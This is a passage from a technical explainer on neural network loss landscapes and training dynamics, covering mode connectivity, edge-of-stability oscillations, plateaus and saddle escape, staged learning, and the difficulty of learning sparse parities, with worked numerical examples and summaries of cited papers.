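| Residual network, 56 layers | CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 30.3% | 32.4% |

The paths are not perfectly flat. On CIFAR-10, the DenseNet's loss at the highest point of the path is almost six times the loss at the ends. This peak is still far below an untrained network's loss of 2.3, and ordinary training got below the peak only after about 205 of its 266 passes through the data.

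Draxler and colleagues conclude that barriers shrink as networks become wider and deeper. Their results on plain convolutional networks mostly support this, but their residual networks on CIFAR-100 showed a larger barrier at greater depth. Along the path between two trained networks, the loss rose above its level at the ends by about 0.07 with 8 layers and 0.25 with 56. These figures are only upper limits on the true barriers, because the method may have missed a lower path.

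*Essential barrier height and a probabilistic approach in characterizing potential landscape* (2023) supports the general trend by another method. It estimates barrier heights from how long two coupled random searches take to meet, and finds that barriers are generally lower in large networks than in small ones. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) found that multidimensional regions of low loss, not just single curves, connect many separately trained networks.

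Draxler and colleagues suggest that spare capacity opens these paths, and the two-weight model shows how. Add a second unit, so that the output for an input of 1 is w₁w₂ + v₁v₂, and start with w = (1, 1) and v = (0, 0). The following steps lead to w = (−1, −1) without any error along the way:

1. Raise v₁ to 1. This has no effect because v₂ is 0.
2. Lower w₂ to 0 while raising v₂ to 1 at the same rate, so that the output stays at 1.
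3. Move w₁ from 1 to −1. This has no effect because w₂ is now 0.
4. Lower w₂ to −1 while lowering v₂ to 0 at the same rate. The output again stays at 1.
5. Return v₁ to 0.

The second unit has removed the barrier.

Gradient descent would not take any of these steps, because the loss is zero throughout and there is no slope to follow. The same caution applies to the image classifiers, because both research groups found a path by using the positions of two networks that already worked. Ordinary training has no second network to aim for. Mode connectivity therefore shows that good solutions are not isolated from one another, but it doesn't show how a network would acquire a capability it lacks. Venturi and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorems do not guarantee that gradient descent will follow a downhill path even where one exists.

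### Small networks and channels to infinity

Small networks can get stuck. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained networks with one to five hidden neurons to reproduce a function of two inputs. In the simplest setup, 10 to 30 percent of runs ended with two neurons that had identical incoming weights. A network with one fewer neuron could compute the same function. Giving each neuron an adjustable constant, as most practical networks do, removed almost all of these traps. The paper also cites earlier work in which networks with little or no spare capacity had whole families of bad minima, and adding a few neurons made training much easier.

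The same study found a less obvious structure, which its authors call a channel to infinity. Along a channel, the incoming weights of two neurons become increasingly alike, while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. The loss keeps falling, but more and more slowly. When the distance between the two sets of incoming weights halves, the slope along the channel falls to about an eighth of its previous value. Unless it is inspected carefully, a network in a channel looks as if it has settled in a flat local minimum.

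The growing weights let the two neurons together approximate a function that neither can compute alone. Let σ be the neurons' nonlinear function, with slope σ′, and suppose the pair computes 10σ(1.05x) − 10σ(0.95x). This is close to xσ′(x). With output weights of 100 and −100 and incoming weights of 1.005 and 0.995, the match is closer. At the end of the channel, the pair would act as a gated linear unit, in which one signal controls how much of another gets through.

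On every dataset Martinelli and colleagues tried, training from random starting weights had a substantial probability of entering a channel, and this happened more often when the target function was rough. Losses in the channels were similar to those at ordinary minima, so ending up in one isn't necessarily bad. In one example with two neurons, the best solution lay at the end of a channel and could not be reached with finite weights. The team expects large models to have channels too, but has not measured how common they are there.

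Gradient descent doesn't get far along a channel in any case, because the walls become steeper as the floor becomes flatter, until the step size is too large for them.

### When the loss rises and falls again

Curvature limits the step size that gradient descent can use. Suppose the loss along one direction is ½Sx², where S is the curvature. A gradient step with step size η replaces x with (1 − ηS)x. If S is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom and lands farther up the other side. With η = 0.1, the threshold is 20, and at S = 25 each step multiplies x by −1.5 and the loss by 2.25.

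Neural networks often cross this threshold without blowing up, as *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) explains. The paper uses "sharpness" for the curvature in the most strongly curved direction. In a typical run, the sharpness rises until it passes 2/η. The weights then start to swing from side to side, and the loss goes up. Soon the sharpness drops below the threshold, the swings die down and the loss falls again. This cycle repeats, while the loss declines over the long run. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. In one example, an image-classifying transformer trained with η = 0.01 reached its threshold of 200 after about 2,900 steps.

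The two-weight model can go through one such episode. Its solution at (2, 0.5) has a sharpness of 8.5. With η = 0.3 the threshold is about 6.7, so gradient descent cannot settle at this solution. If it starts nearby, at (2, 0.51), the loss climbs from 0.0004 to 0.62 in nine steps. By the fifteenth step the loss is below 0.001 again, and the weights settle near (1.42, 0.70), where the sharpness is about 5.

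The swings themselves cause the sharpness to fall. Let w̄ be the average position of the weights, u the direction of the swing and x the displacement along it. The slope that gradient descent follows is then approximately

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The first term is the ordinary slope at the average position. The second pushes the weights back and forth and averages out to zero, because x is positive about as much as it is negative. The third doesn't average out, because x² is never negative. It contains the slope of the sharpness, so a downhill step on the loss is also a small downhill step on the sharpness, and this effect is stronger when the swings are larger.

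Cohen and colleagues use this reasoning to derive an equation for the central flow, the smoothed path left after averaging out the swings. They prove that the loss along this path never rises. When a single direction is unstable, the average observed loss exceeds the loss on the central flow by the average of x² divided by η. With η = 0.01 and x swinging by about 0.01, the difference is about 0.01. The loss on the central flow can therefore be used to measure progress, because it falls steadily while the observed loss fluctuates.

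In experiments, the central flow closely tracked both the weights and the smoothed loss across several architectures. But the derivation is informal, and the match gets worse with very large step sizes or large spikes in the loss. The theory covers only training that uses the whole dataset at every step. Similar behaviour occurs with mini-batches, but there is no equivalent of the central flow for them yet. The theory also doesn't explain why the sharpness tends to rise.

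A temporary rise in the loss is therefore weak evidence that a network has crossed a barrier. In the two-weight run, the loss rose more than a thousandfold as the weights moved from one solution to another, but the curve w₁w₂ = 1 connects the two solutions, and the loss is zero everywhere along it. The weights were bouncing between the walls of the low-loss region around that curve without leaving it.

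Large steps can move a search out of a true local minimum, but they can also prevent it from settling at a better solution. On the one-weight curve, the curvature is 36 at the local minimum w = 0 and 72 at the global minimum w = 3. Gradient descent can settle at w = 0 only if the step size η is below about 0.056, and at w = 3 only if η is below about 0.028. An engineer who used steps large enough to escape w = 0 would therefore have to shrink them later to settle at w = 3.

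## How does gradient descent build a mechanism whose parts do nothing alone?

If each part of a mechanism is useless without the rest, the loss seems to have no slope that would lead gradient descent to build any of the parts.

In online discussions of AI safety, some argue that gradient descent avoids this problem because it changes all the weights at once. They say a mutation usually alters one thing, so evolution has to assemble a mechanism piece by piece, and each piece must be useful when it appears. (This overstates the constraint on evolution, because drift and tunnelling can get past steps that don't help.) A gradient step, they argue, could strengthen every piece together and so build an algorithm that does nothing until it is complete. Others reply that gradient descent also requires each change to help, and on an even finer scale than evolution does.

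The mathematics favours the reply. If gᵢ is the slope for weight i, a gradient step changes that weight by −ηgᵢ. When the step is small, the loss changes by about

−η(g₁² + g₂² + g₃² + ...)

Each term is the change that would result from moving one weight alone. No term covers the benefit of moving two weights together. A weight therefore moves only if a slight change to it would help while all the others stay fixed. This is why gradient descent cannot leave (0, 0) in the two-weight model.

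But a part can meet this requirement without being useful by itself. It only has to make a slight difference when it is slightly stronger, given what the other parts are doing at the time.

### A product of parts

Suppose a network's output is the product of k weights, w₁w₂...wₖ, and the correct output is 1. If any weight is zero, the output is zero, so no part does anything without the others. Let the loss be half the squared error, ½(1 − w₁w₂...wₖ)². With k = 2, this is the earlier two-weight model, except that the factor of ½ halves the slopes. The numbers below come from solving this model directly, not from a published result.

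Every weight starts at the same small value ε, so by symmetry the weights stay equal, and a single number w describes them all. With very small steps, training follows a smooth curve called gradient flow. Time t is then the step size multiplied by the number of steps, so with η = 0.1, ten steps make one unit of time. The weights grow at the rate

dw/dt = (1 − wᵏ)wᵏ⁻¹

The first factor is the remaining error. The second is the product of the other weights, which determines how much the output changes when one weight grows. With three weights at 0.1, the product of the other two is 0.01, so raising one weight by 0.01 raises the output by 0.0001. The slope is therefore small but not zero.

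While w is small, the error is close to 1 and the rate is about wᵏ⁻¹. With two parts, the rate is about w, so the weights grow exponentially and the wait before they become large is about ln(1/ε). With three or more parts, growth is much slower at first, and the wait is about ε^−(k−2)/(k−2). The table gives the waits for ε = 0.1, with the last column calculated from the full equation.

| Parts | Approximate wait | In the example | Time until the output reaches 0.5 |
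|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ln(1/ε) | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1/ε | 10 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 1/(2ε²) | 50 | 49.7 |
| 5 | 1/(3ε³) | 333 | 333.3 |

The loss never rises during the wait, because under gradient flow it changes at a rate of minus the sum of the squared slopes. The search therefore crosses a plateau, not a barrier. With five parts, the weights grow from 0.1 to about 0.22 in the first 300 of the 333 units of time, but the output is still below 0.0005. The output reaches 0.02 at about 330, and almost all the visible improvement comes in the last few units.

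The wait grows steeply with the number of parts. Ten parts that start at 0.1 take about 12.5 million units of time. At this starting value, each additional part multiplies the wait by at most ten. In the earlier evolutionary example, an additional neutral mutation multiplied the wait by about 18, and an additional harmful one by 10,000. The wait also depends strongly on the starting value, and ten parts that start at 0.5 take only about 32 units.

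Gradient descent can build a mechanism whose parts do nothing alone because the weights vary continuously and start slightly away from zero, so even an incomplete mechanism has a faint effect on the output. Changing all the weights at once contributes little. A procedure that updated one weight at a time, in rotation, would climb the same slope but need about k times as many updates. Evolution could also build a mechanism gradually wherever mutations can strengthen a part slightly, although in a finite population chance can outweigh a very small advantage.

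Random starting weights can also have the wrong sign. If three weights start at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, the wait is about 12. If the third starts at −0.05 instead, the output is negative at first. The two larger weights shrink to about 0.087 while the third rises to zero, and then all three grow. The wait doubles to about 24. The loss falls throughout, even while the two larger weights are shrinking.

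### How weight decay creates a barrier

Engineers often add a penalty for large weights to the loss. This is weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at a rate proportional to its size. If the penalty is ½λ times the sum of the squared weights, the growth rate in the product model becomes

dw/dt = (1 − wᵏ)wᵏ⁻¹ − λw

With two parts, weight decay only slows the growth. At λ = 0.1, small weights grow at a rate of 0.9w instead of w. With three parts, small weights gain w² and lose λw, so they grow only if w is larger than λ. Weights that start below about 0.1 shrink to zero, and the mechanism never forms. Weights that start above this threshold end up at about 0.96, where the output is 0.90. If they start just above it, at 0.12, weight decay more than doubles the time the mechanism takes to form.

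The penalty turns the plateau into a barrier. The loss including the penalty is 0.5 when all three weights are zero, 0.5005 at the threshold and about 0.145 at the trained solution. Every path from zero to the trained solution must climb at least as high as the threshold, because equal weights give the largest product, and therefore the lowest loss, for any given sum of squared weights. The barrier is only 0.0005 high, but gradient descent with small, exact steps cannot cross it.

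The threshold rises with the number of parts. At λ = 0.1, it is about 0.32 for four parts and 0.47 for five. Weaker decay lowers it, but even at λ = 0.001, five parts must start above about 0.1. The barrier exists only when the loss includes the penalty. The prediction error alone falls all the way from small positive weights to the solution.

### Saddle escape in deep networks

The product model is a network with one neuron per layer and no nonlinearity. Wider, nonlinear networks can wait for the same reason, as Rawal and DeWeese (2026) show in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*. They study networks with a single output, any number of layers, and a smooth nonlinearity such as tanh, a curve that is nearly straight around zero and levels off on both sides. The first r layers start with small weights of scale ε, and the remaining layers start at an ordinary scale. Up to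 constant factors, the time to leave the saddle point near zero is

- 1/Γ if r = 1
- ln(1/ε)/Γ if r = 2
- ε^−(r−2)/Γ if r is 3 or more

Γ measures how strongly the correct output correlates with the inputs, and doubling it halves the wait. It is the length of the vector obtained by multiplying each input by its correct output and averaging over the data.

The powers of ε are the same as in the product model, but r counts only the layers that start small. The total number of layers and their width affect only the constant factors. A very deep network can therefore avoid the enormous wait of a ten-part product if most of its layers start large enough to pass the signal on.

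The theory works because a smooth nonlinearity is almost a straight line near zero; tanh(0.1), for example, is 0.0997. In a purely linear network, the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers stays constant during gradient flow, so layers that start small grow together, as the equal weights do in the product model. With a nonlinearity σ, this balance is only approximate, and the error depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where z is the signal entering a neuron. For tanh, this quantity is about −0.0007 at z = 0.1, and halving z makes it about eight times smaller. Rawal and DeWeese prove that the errors remain small enough until the network has left the saddle point. The escape then reduces to the growth of one signal through the network, which grows faster as it gets stronger.

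They also compared the formula with simulated training for r from 1 to 6. For each r, they used the smallest value of ε to set the unknown constant, then predicted the escape times for the other values, with 12 random starts. The predictions closely matched the simulations.

The formula requires Γ to be above zero, so it does not apply to tasks where no single input correlates with the answer. One example is the product of two random signs, a simple case of the parity tasks in the next section. When a task has several features, their contributions to Γ can reinforce or cancel each other, so two strong features can produce a weak combined signal and a long wait.

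This theory doesn't cover ReLU networks, because ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, but a related result covers many of them. In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, Kumar and Haupt (2025) discuss networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by cᴸ, as happens in a ReLU network with L layers and no added constants. If the weights start at scale δ, they stay at that scale for a time of order δ^−(L−2) while turning towards particular directions. The weights of some neurons become nearly zero, while others take on directions that will matter after the escape.

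### Two channels learned in turn

Most tasks require more than one mechanism, and a network that leaves one saddle point can arrive near another. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The loss then falls in stages, with a plateau near each saddle point.

Linear networks are the simplest case. A linear map from several inputs to several outputs splits into independent channels, called modes, each of which turns one pattern of inputs into one pattern of outputs. A mode's strength is its singular value. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) credit Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) with showing that a linear network learns the modes one after another if its starting weights line up with them.

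Suppose a two-layer linear network has to learn one mode of strength 3 and another of strength 1. Each mode behaves like a separate product of two equal weights, with the mode's strength s as its target. If a is the strength learned so far, then da/dt = 2a(s − a). Starting from a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

With starting weights of 0.001, a₀ is one in a million, and training goes as follows.

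| Time | Strong mode (target 3) | Weak mode (target 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.00001 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.00005 | 4.55 |
| 3 | 2.87 | 0.0004 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 3.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The strong mode reaches half its target at about time 2.5, and the weak one at about time 6.9. Between these times, the loss stays near 0.5 because the network is close to a saddle point, where it has learned the strong mode but the weak mode is still near zero. The weak mode grows throughout this plateau, from 0.0004 at time 3 to 0.02 at time 5, so its strength is a progress measure, a quantity that rises steadily while the visible score is still flat.

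Random starting weights don't line up with the modes, but gradient descent can align them before the loss changes much. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* shows that, with suitably prepared inputs, this happens in a short early phase whose length doesn't depend on how small the starting weights are. The strengths then grow in order, strongest first. A mode of strength x appears after a time of about ln(1/ρ)/(2x), where ρ is proportional to the square of the starting weights' scale, so a mode half as strong takes about twice as long.

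### Alternating Gradient Flows, step by step

Kunin and colleagues extend this picture to two-layer networks with nonlinear neurons. Their method, Alternating Gradient Flows, predicts when each neuron starts contributing to the output and how far the loss then falls. It classifies neurons that contribute as active, and those whose weights are too small to contribute noticeably as dormant. All neurons start dormant.

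1. Compute the residual, which is the correct output minus the output of the active neurons.
2. Let each dormant neuron turn towards a direction in which its response matches the residual better. The average product of its response and the residual is its utility.
3. Add up each dormant neuron's utility over time. When one neuron's total reaches a threshold set by its starting size, make that neuron active.
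4. Let all the active neurons lower the loss together until it stops falling. Then return to step 1, keeping the sizes and directions that the remaining dormant neurons have reached.

The plateaus occur during steps 2 and 3, and step 4 produces the drops. The dormant neurons barely affect the output or one another, so the method can treat each one separately. An active neuron can also become dormant again if step 4 brings its weights back near zero.

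The thresholds in step 3 match the waiting times in the product model. If a neuron multiplies two weights and starts at size ε, its threshold is ln(1/ε). If it multiplies k weights, where k is at least 3, the threshold is (ε^−(k−2) − 1)/(k−2). The time to reach the threshold also depends on the utility, so a direction with higher utility can make up for a smaller starting size. In the two-mode example, the method gives jump times of roughly 2.3 and 6.9, close to when the modes are half learned.

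Kunin and colleagues also apply the method to modular addition, which is addition on a circle. With 20 positions, 15 + 8 equals 3. Their network receives each number as a pattern of 20 values shifted round the circle by that many places, and it has to output the same pattern shifted by the sum. Each neuron adds a weighted sum of one number's pattern to a weighted sum of the other's, squares the result and multiplies it by output weights. To carry out the addition, a neuron needs three parts, which are incoming weights for the first number, incoming weights for the second, and output weights. If any of these is missing, the neuron's initial utility is zero.

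In their experiment, the pattern had three waves, with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the strongest wave first, then the middle one, then the weakest. The team's formula gives loss levels of about 6.6 at the start and then 1.6, 0.3 and zero. The 18 neurons formed three groups, one for each wave, and in theory six neurons are enough to capture one wave completely. The maximum utility grows with the cube of a wave's strength, so the lower bound on the wait is eight times as long for a wave half as strong, if the largest dormant neuron is the same size in both cases.

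The method is better established in some cases than in others. For diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights, Kunin and colleagues prove that the method agrees with gradient flow as the starting weights shrink to zero. For fully connected linear networks, they conjecture the sequence of stages and support it with experiments. In the modular addition analysis, they assume that a whole group of neurons becomes active at once and don't calculate the exact jump times.

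### Why simpler solutions come first

Stages like these produce a simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple solutions before complex ones. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) defines a simple solution as one that needs few units. A unit can be a neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that a network slides across an image) or an attention head. In this account, a wide network first behaves as if it had one unit, then two, and so on.

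They show that larger networks contain the solutions of smaller ones. Suppose a one-unit network has reached its lowest possible loss, so all its slopes are zero. Adding a second unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are zero changes neither the output nor the existing slopes. The new unit's slopes are usually zero too, for the same reason that both slopes are zero at (0, 0) in the two-weight model. The larger network is then also at a point of zero slope, but it can usually reach a lower loss by using the new unit, which makes the point a saddle.

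The network also stays simple along the routes between these saddle points. Two units with exactly the same weights get the same gradient updates, so they stay identical and the network acts as if it had one unit fewer. A unit whose weights are all zero stays at zero, which has the same effect. A network that starts near such a configuration can stay near it for a long time, until the next unit or direction grows enough to matter.

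Two mechanisms can make one direction or one unit grow far ahead of the rest. In two-layer linear networks, the data determine which direction grows first, because all the units grow fastest along the strongest mode. If the weights start at size ε, then by the time those along this mode reach about 1, those along a weaker mode have reached only about ε^(1−s₂/s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of the stronger and weaker modes. With ε = 0.001 and strengths of 3 and 1, the weights along the weaker mode have reached 0.01. With strengths of 3 and 2.7, they have reached about 0.5, so the network learns the two modes almost together.

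In other networks, the starting weights determine which units grow first. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with units that grow at a rate equal to the square of their size. If one unit starts at 0.01 and another at 0.008, the larger reaches 1 at time 99, when the smaller is still below 0.04. Under ordinary exponential growth, the smaller would be at 0.8 by the time the larger reached 1. Linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention without the usual nonlinearity, behaves like the first case, so its heads become useful one at a time.

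The team tested the mechanisms' different predictions in simulations. Widening the linear networks had little effect on their plateaus. Adding heads to linear self-attention shortened its plateaus, because the largest starting weights are closer together when there are more heads. Making all the modes equally strong removed every plateau except the initial one from the linear networks, but the attention models still learned in stages. Larger random starting weights shortened the plateaus in both kinds of network.

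The order of the stages can therefore come from the data or from chance differences in the starting weights. If the data sets the order, two networks with different random starts should learn the modes in the same order. Chance differences in the starting weights may instead make different heads or neurons develop first in each run. The features they learn can still follow an order set by the data, as the waves in modular addition do, because stronger waves give every dormant neuron a higher utility.

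### Where stages blur or disappear

Much of this theory assumes small starting weights. According to Zhang and colleagues, networks with large random starting weights generally do not learn in stages, because they start far from the configurations in which a network acts like a smaller one. But learning in stages does not strictly require small weights. When the team started linear networks with large weights confined to a few directions, the loss first dropped quickly, without an initial plateau, and then went through the usual plateaus and drops.

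The nonlinearity matters too. A two-layer tanh network with small starting weights first grows along one direction, as a linear network does. But as the weights get larger, nothing constrains it to keep acting like a one-unit network, and Zhang and colleagues think such networks probably don't have saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general. Rawal and DeWeese's escape times for tanh networks are consistent with this, because their analysis covers only the first escape. They find that, with a single output, several features start to grow together during that escape rather than one after another.

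A larger gap concerns deeper networks. Kunin and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it applies only to two-layer networks. Zhang and colleagues prove that the inherited saddle points also exist in deep networks, but their analysis of how training moves between them covers only two layers. In their simulations, some deeper networks also learn in stages, and other researchers have reported stages in attention models. Kumar and Haupt still describe establishing saddle-to-saddle dynamics over a whole training run as an open problem, especially in deeper networks.

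The loss curves of practical networks also don't always have visible steps. Kunin and colleagues suggest that a smooth curve may be the sum of many small transitions. The two-mode formula shows how transitions could merge. With starting weights of 0.001 and strengths of 1 and 0.95, the modes reach half strength only about 0.3 units of time apart, but each takes about 2.2 units to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its full strength, so the two drops in loss merge into one.

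*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* analyzes networks whose inputs, hidden neurons and outputs all increase in number together, which also increases the number of modes. In the limit of large networks, the separate stages become one continuous process. The network still learns the stronger modes before the weaker ones, but the loss falls smoothly once learning becomes visible. In simulations with 500 inputs, the network learned the modes in order from strongest to weakest, as the theory predicts.

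Realistic networks may also go through a different kind of abrupt change, in which many weights reorganise together and no single mode or unit escapes first. The two-layer theories do not rule this out, so a sudden drop in a large network's loss does not by itself show that the network has left a saddle point of the kind described here. Showing that would require measuring the weights during the plateau to see whether one direction or unit was already growing.

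## Which tasks can be learned only by way of easier ones?

Rawal and DeWeese's formula for the time to leave a saddle point does not cover tasks in which no single input correlates with the answer. The standard example is sparse parity.

The input is a string of n random bits, each equally likely to be on or off. The answer is whether an even or odd number of k hidden bits are on, and the network isn't told which bits those are. If we write on as −1 and off as 1, the answer is the product of the hidden bits, which is 1 for an even number and −1 for an odd number. If the hidden bits are x₁, x₂ and x₃, for example, the answer is x₁x₂x₃.

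### Knowing two bits out of three

Here are all eight cases, with the results of guessing x₁ or x₁x₂ instead.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Answer | Guess x₁ | Guess x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | right | right |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | wrong | wrong |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | right | wrong |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | right | right |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | wrong | wrong |
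| −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | wrong | right |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | right | wrong |

Suppose the answer is x₁x₂x₃, where each bit is 1 or −1 at random. The guesses x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₄ are each right only half the time. The correlation between a guess and the answer is the average of their product. Since any bit times itself is 1, multiplying the answer by x₁x₂ leaves x₃, and multiplying it by x₁x₂x₄, which has two bits right and one wrong, leaves x₃x₄. Both average to zero. A learner that tries out sets of bits therefore gets no hint that it is close until it has exactly the right set.

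The data contain enough information to identify the right set. With 50 bits there are 19,600 possible sets of three. Each example contradicts about half of the wrong sets, so 25 examples almost always leave only the right one. In general, about k log n examples are enough in principle to identify k relevant bits among n (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*). The hard part is the computation needed to find the set.

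### The statistical query bound

Gradient descent works with averages over examples, which limits how fast it can find a parity. The statistical query model describes learners of this kind. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) defines it as a model in which the learner never sees individual examples but can query how often some property holds in the data and get an answer accurate to within a tolerance τ.

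*On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (2024) explains that squared error restricts the learner's use of the labels even further. If f is the network's output, y is the correct answer and f′ is the rate at which the output changes with one weight, then the slope of (f − y)² for that weight is 2ff′ − 2yf′. The labels enter only through the average of yf′, which is a correlation between the answer and f′, a function of the input.

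Suppose the learner asks how strongly the answer correlates with a function g, whose values lie between −1 and 1. Different parities have zero correlation with one another, like perpendicular directions in space. The squares of g's correlations with them therefore add up to at most 1, so at most 100 parities can have a correlation with g of 0.1 or more. If τ is 0.1, zero is an acceptable reply for all the others, so one query may rule out only 100 sets. If the hidden set contains three of 50 bits, the learner may need nearly 200 queries. If it contains six of 100 bits, there are 1.2 billion possible sets, and the learner may need 12 million queries.

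The number of sets grows roughly as n to the power of k, and so does the computation required. More precise replies reduce the number of queries, but estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples. The number of queries times the number of examples per query is still about the number of sets.

The bound does not apply to Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, because it combines individual examples instead of averaging over them. If all the labels are correct, each example is an equation about the hidden bits, and Gaussian elimination finds them quickly from about n examples. It fails if a few labels are wrong, and Barak and colleagues report a common belief that the number of steps any method needs then grows as n raised to a power proportional to k. Some special kinds of parity are exceptions. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and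 the Statistical Query Model* describes one that an algorithm can learn from noisy labels, although no statistical query learner can.

### Staircases and leaps

The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ includes the same three-way parity, but gradient descent can learn it much faster. The target correlates with x₁, so gradient descent has a slope towards x₁ from the start. It doesn't correlate with x₂ alone, but among the inputs with x₁ = 1, it equals 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, which averages 2 when x₂ is 1 and 0 when x₂ is −1. A neuron that already responds to x₁ therefore has a slope towards x₂. When x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the target is 2 + x₃, so gradient descent can then find x₃ too. Researchers call such a target a staircase.

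Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, use leap complexity to measure how far a target is from a staircase. The target can be written as a sum of products, and the products can be put in different orders. Each order has a largest number of new variables that any one product introduces. The leap is the smallest such number across all orders.

They conjecture that a target with leap L takes about n^(L−1) training steps if L is at least 2, and about n steps if L is 1. Each step uses one fresh example. The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

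| Target | New variables per product | Leap | Steps | With n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 3 | n² | 10,000 |
| x₁ + x₂x₃ | 1, 2 | 2 | n | 100 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | n | 100 |
| x₁ + x₁...x₅ + x₁...x₉ + x₁...x₁₄ | 1, 4, 4, 5 | 5 | n⁴ | 100 million |

Each step also takes about n operations per neuron, so learning x₁x₂x₃ takes about n³ operations in total, consistent with the statistical query bound.

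Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 neurons on the last target in the table, with n = 100 inputs. It learned the four products in order, after roughly n, n³, n³ and n⁴ steps, with a plateau before each drop in the error. By the same formula, the 14-way product alone would take about n¹³ steps, or 10²⁶. Adding the easier products gives the network more to learn but greatly reduces the number of steps it needs.

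*How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2024) finds a similar dependence when each step uses a large batch of new examples. In its simulations, training the first layer for a single step let the network fit both terms of x₁ + x₁x₂. On x₁ + x₂x₃, the network did no better after that step than with the first layer left at its random starting weights, because the second term does not include x₁.

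### What the leap formula assumes

The conjecture covers fully connected networks whose random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction. The inputs must be independent, either random signs or Gaussian numbers, and the target must depend on a small, fixed number of them. Training must use squared error and use each example only once. The conjecture also excludes certain exact combinations of coefficients, for which even a staircase can be hard to learn.

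Abbe and colleagues prove less than they conjecture. Their proof that training succeeds covers two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs and particular families of targets, trained one layer at a time with the weights kept within limits. Their lower bound applies to learners that use correlational queries, not to ordinary training on one example at a time. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) had already supported the easy end of the scale by showing that, for two-layer networks, having leap 1 is necessary and nearly sufficient for learning from a number of examples proportional to n.

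Changing the loss can get past the bound. Take y = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃, which has leap 2 because no single variable correlates with it. Multiplying out shows that

y³ = 7y + 6x₂

so the cube of the label does correlate with x₂. If the loss is the fourth power of the error instead of the square, the slope contains y³ while the output is still near zero. Gradient descent can then find x₂, after which each product adds only one variable. Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, find that the cost depends crucially on the loss, and that squared error gives a learner no more than correlational queries do. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) describes an algorithm that transforms the labels of certain polynomials so that their leap is at most 2.

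Reusing data has a similar effect. After one step on a batch, the neurons' responses to those examples depend on their labels, so the slopes in the next step contain transformed labels. In *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) simulated this with 5,000 Gaussian inputs and a target of leap 3, z³ − 3z, where z is a hidden combination of the inputs. The network picked up the hidden direction within two steps when it trained on the same batch, but did not pick it up when it trained on fresh batches. The result disproved a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues about how little reuse could help. Targets that stay the same when z changes sign remained hard with or without reuse.

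Transforming the labels does not help a network learn a plain parity. The answer y is always 1 or −1, so any function of it has the form a + by and correlates only with what y already correlates with. Training repeatedly on the same examples can still reduce the number needed. Barak and colleagues found that networks could learn a parity this way from far fewer than nᵏ examples, although they sometimes memorised the examples long before they learned the rule.

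### Progress beneath a flat curve

Ordinary networks learn small parities nearly as fast as the bound allows. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network, mostly with two layers, on parities of k bits hidden among n, where k was two to four and n was 10, 20 or 30. For every combination of network, k and n, at least one of the step sizes tried brought a fifth or more of the runs to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. The time needed grew as a power of n, with an exponent roughly proportional to k. For almost all the networks, the error stayed near chance for most of the run and then fell quickly.

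The slopes contain a faint signal from the start of training, although a curve like that could come from weights wandering at random until they hit on the right set of bits. The response of a neuron that reads every input correlates slightly with many different products of bits at once, so the search doesn't go through the sets one at a time.

Suppose a ReLU neuron has five inputs, each 1 or −1, with all its weights starting at 1, and is trained to make its output agree with the answer x₁x₂. The neuron is active only when most inputs are 1. Training changes w₁ in proportion to the average of x₁x₂ times x₁, which simplifies to x₂, over all inputs, with inactive cases counted as zero. This average is 0.1875. For w₃, the corresponding average of x₁x₂x₃ is −0.0625. By symmetry, the two relevant weights grow while the other three shrink, although neither x₁ nor x₂ alone correlates with the answer.

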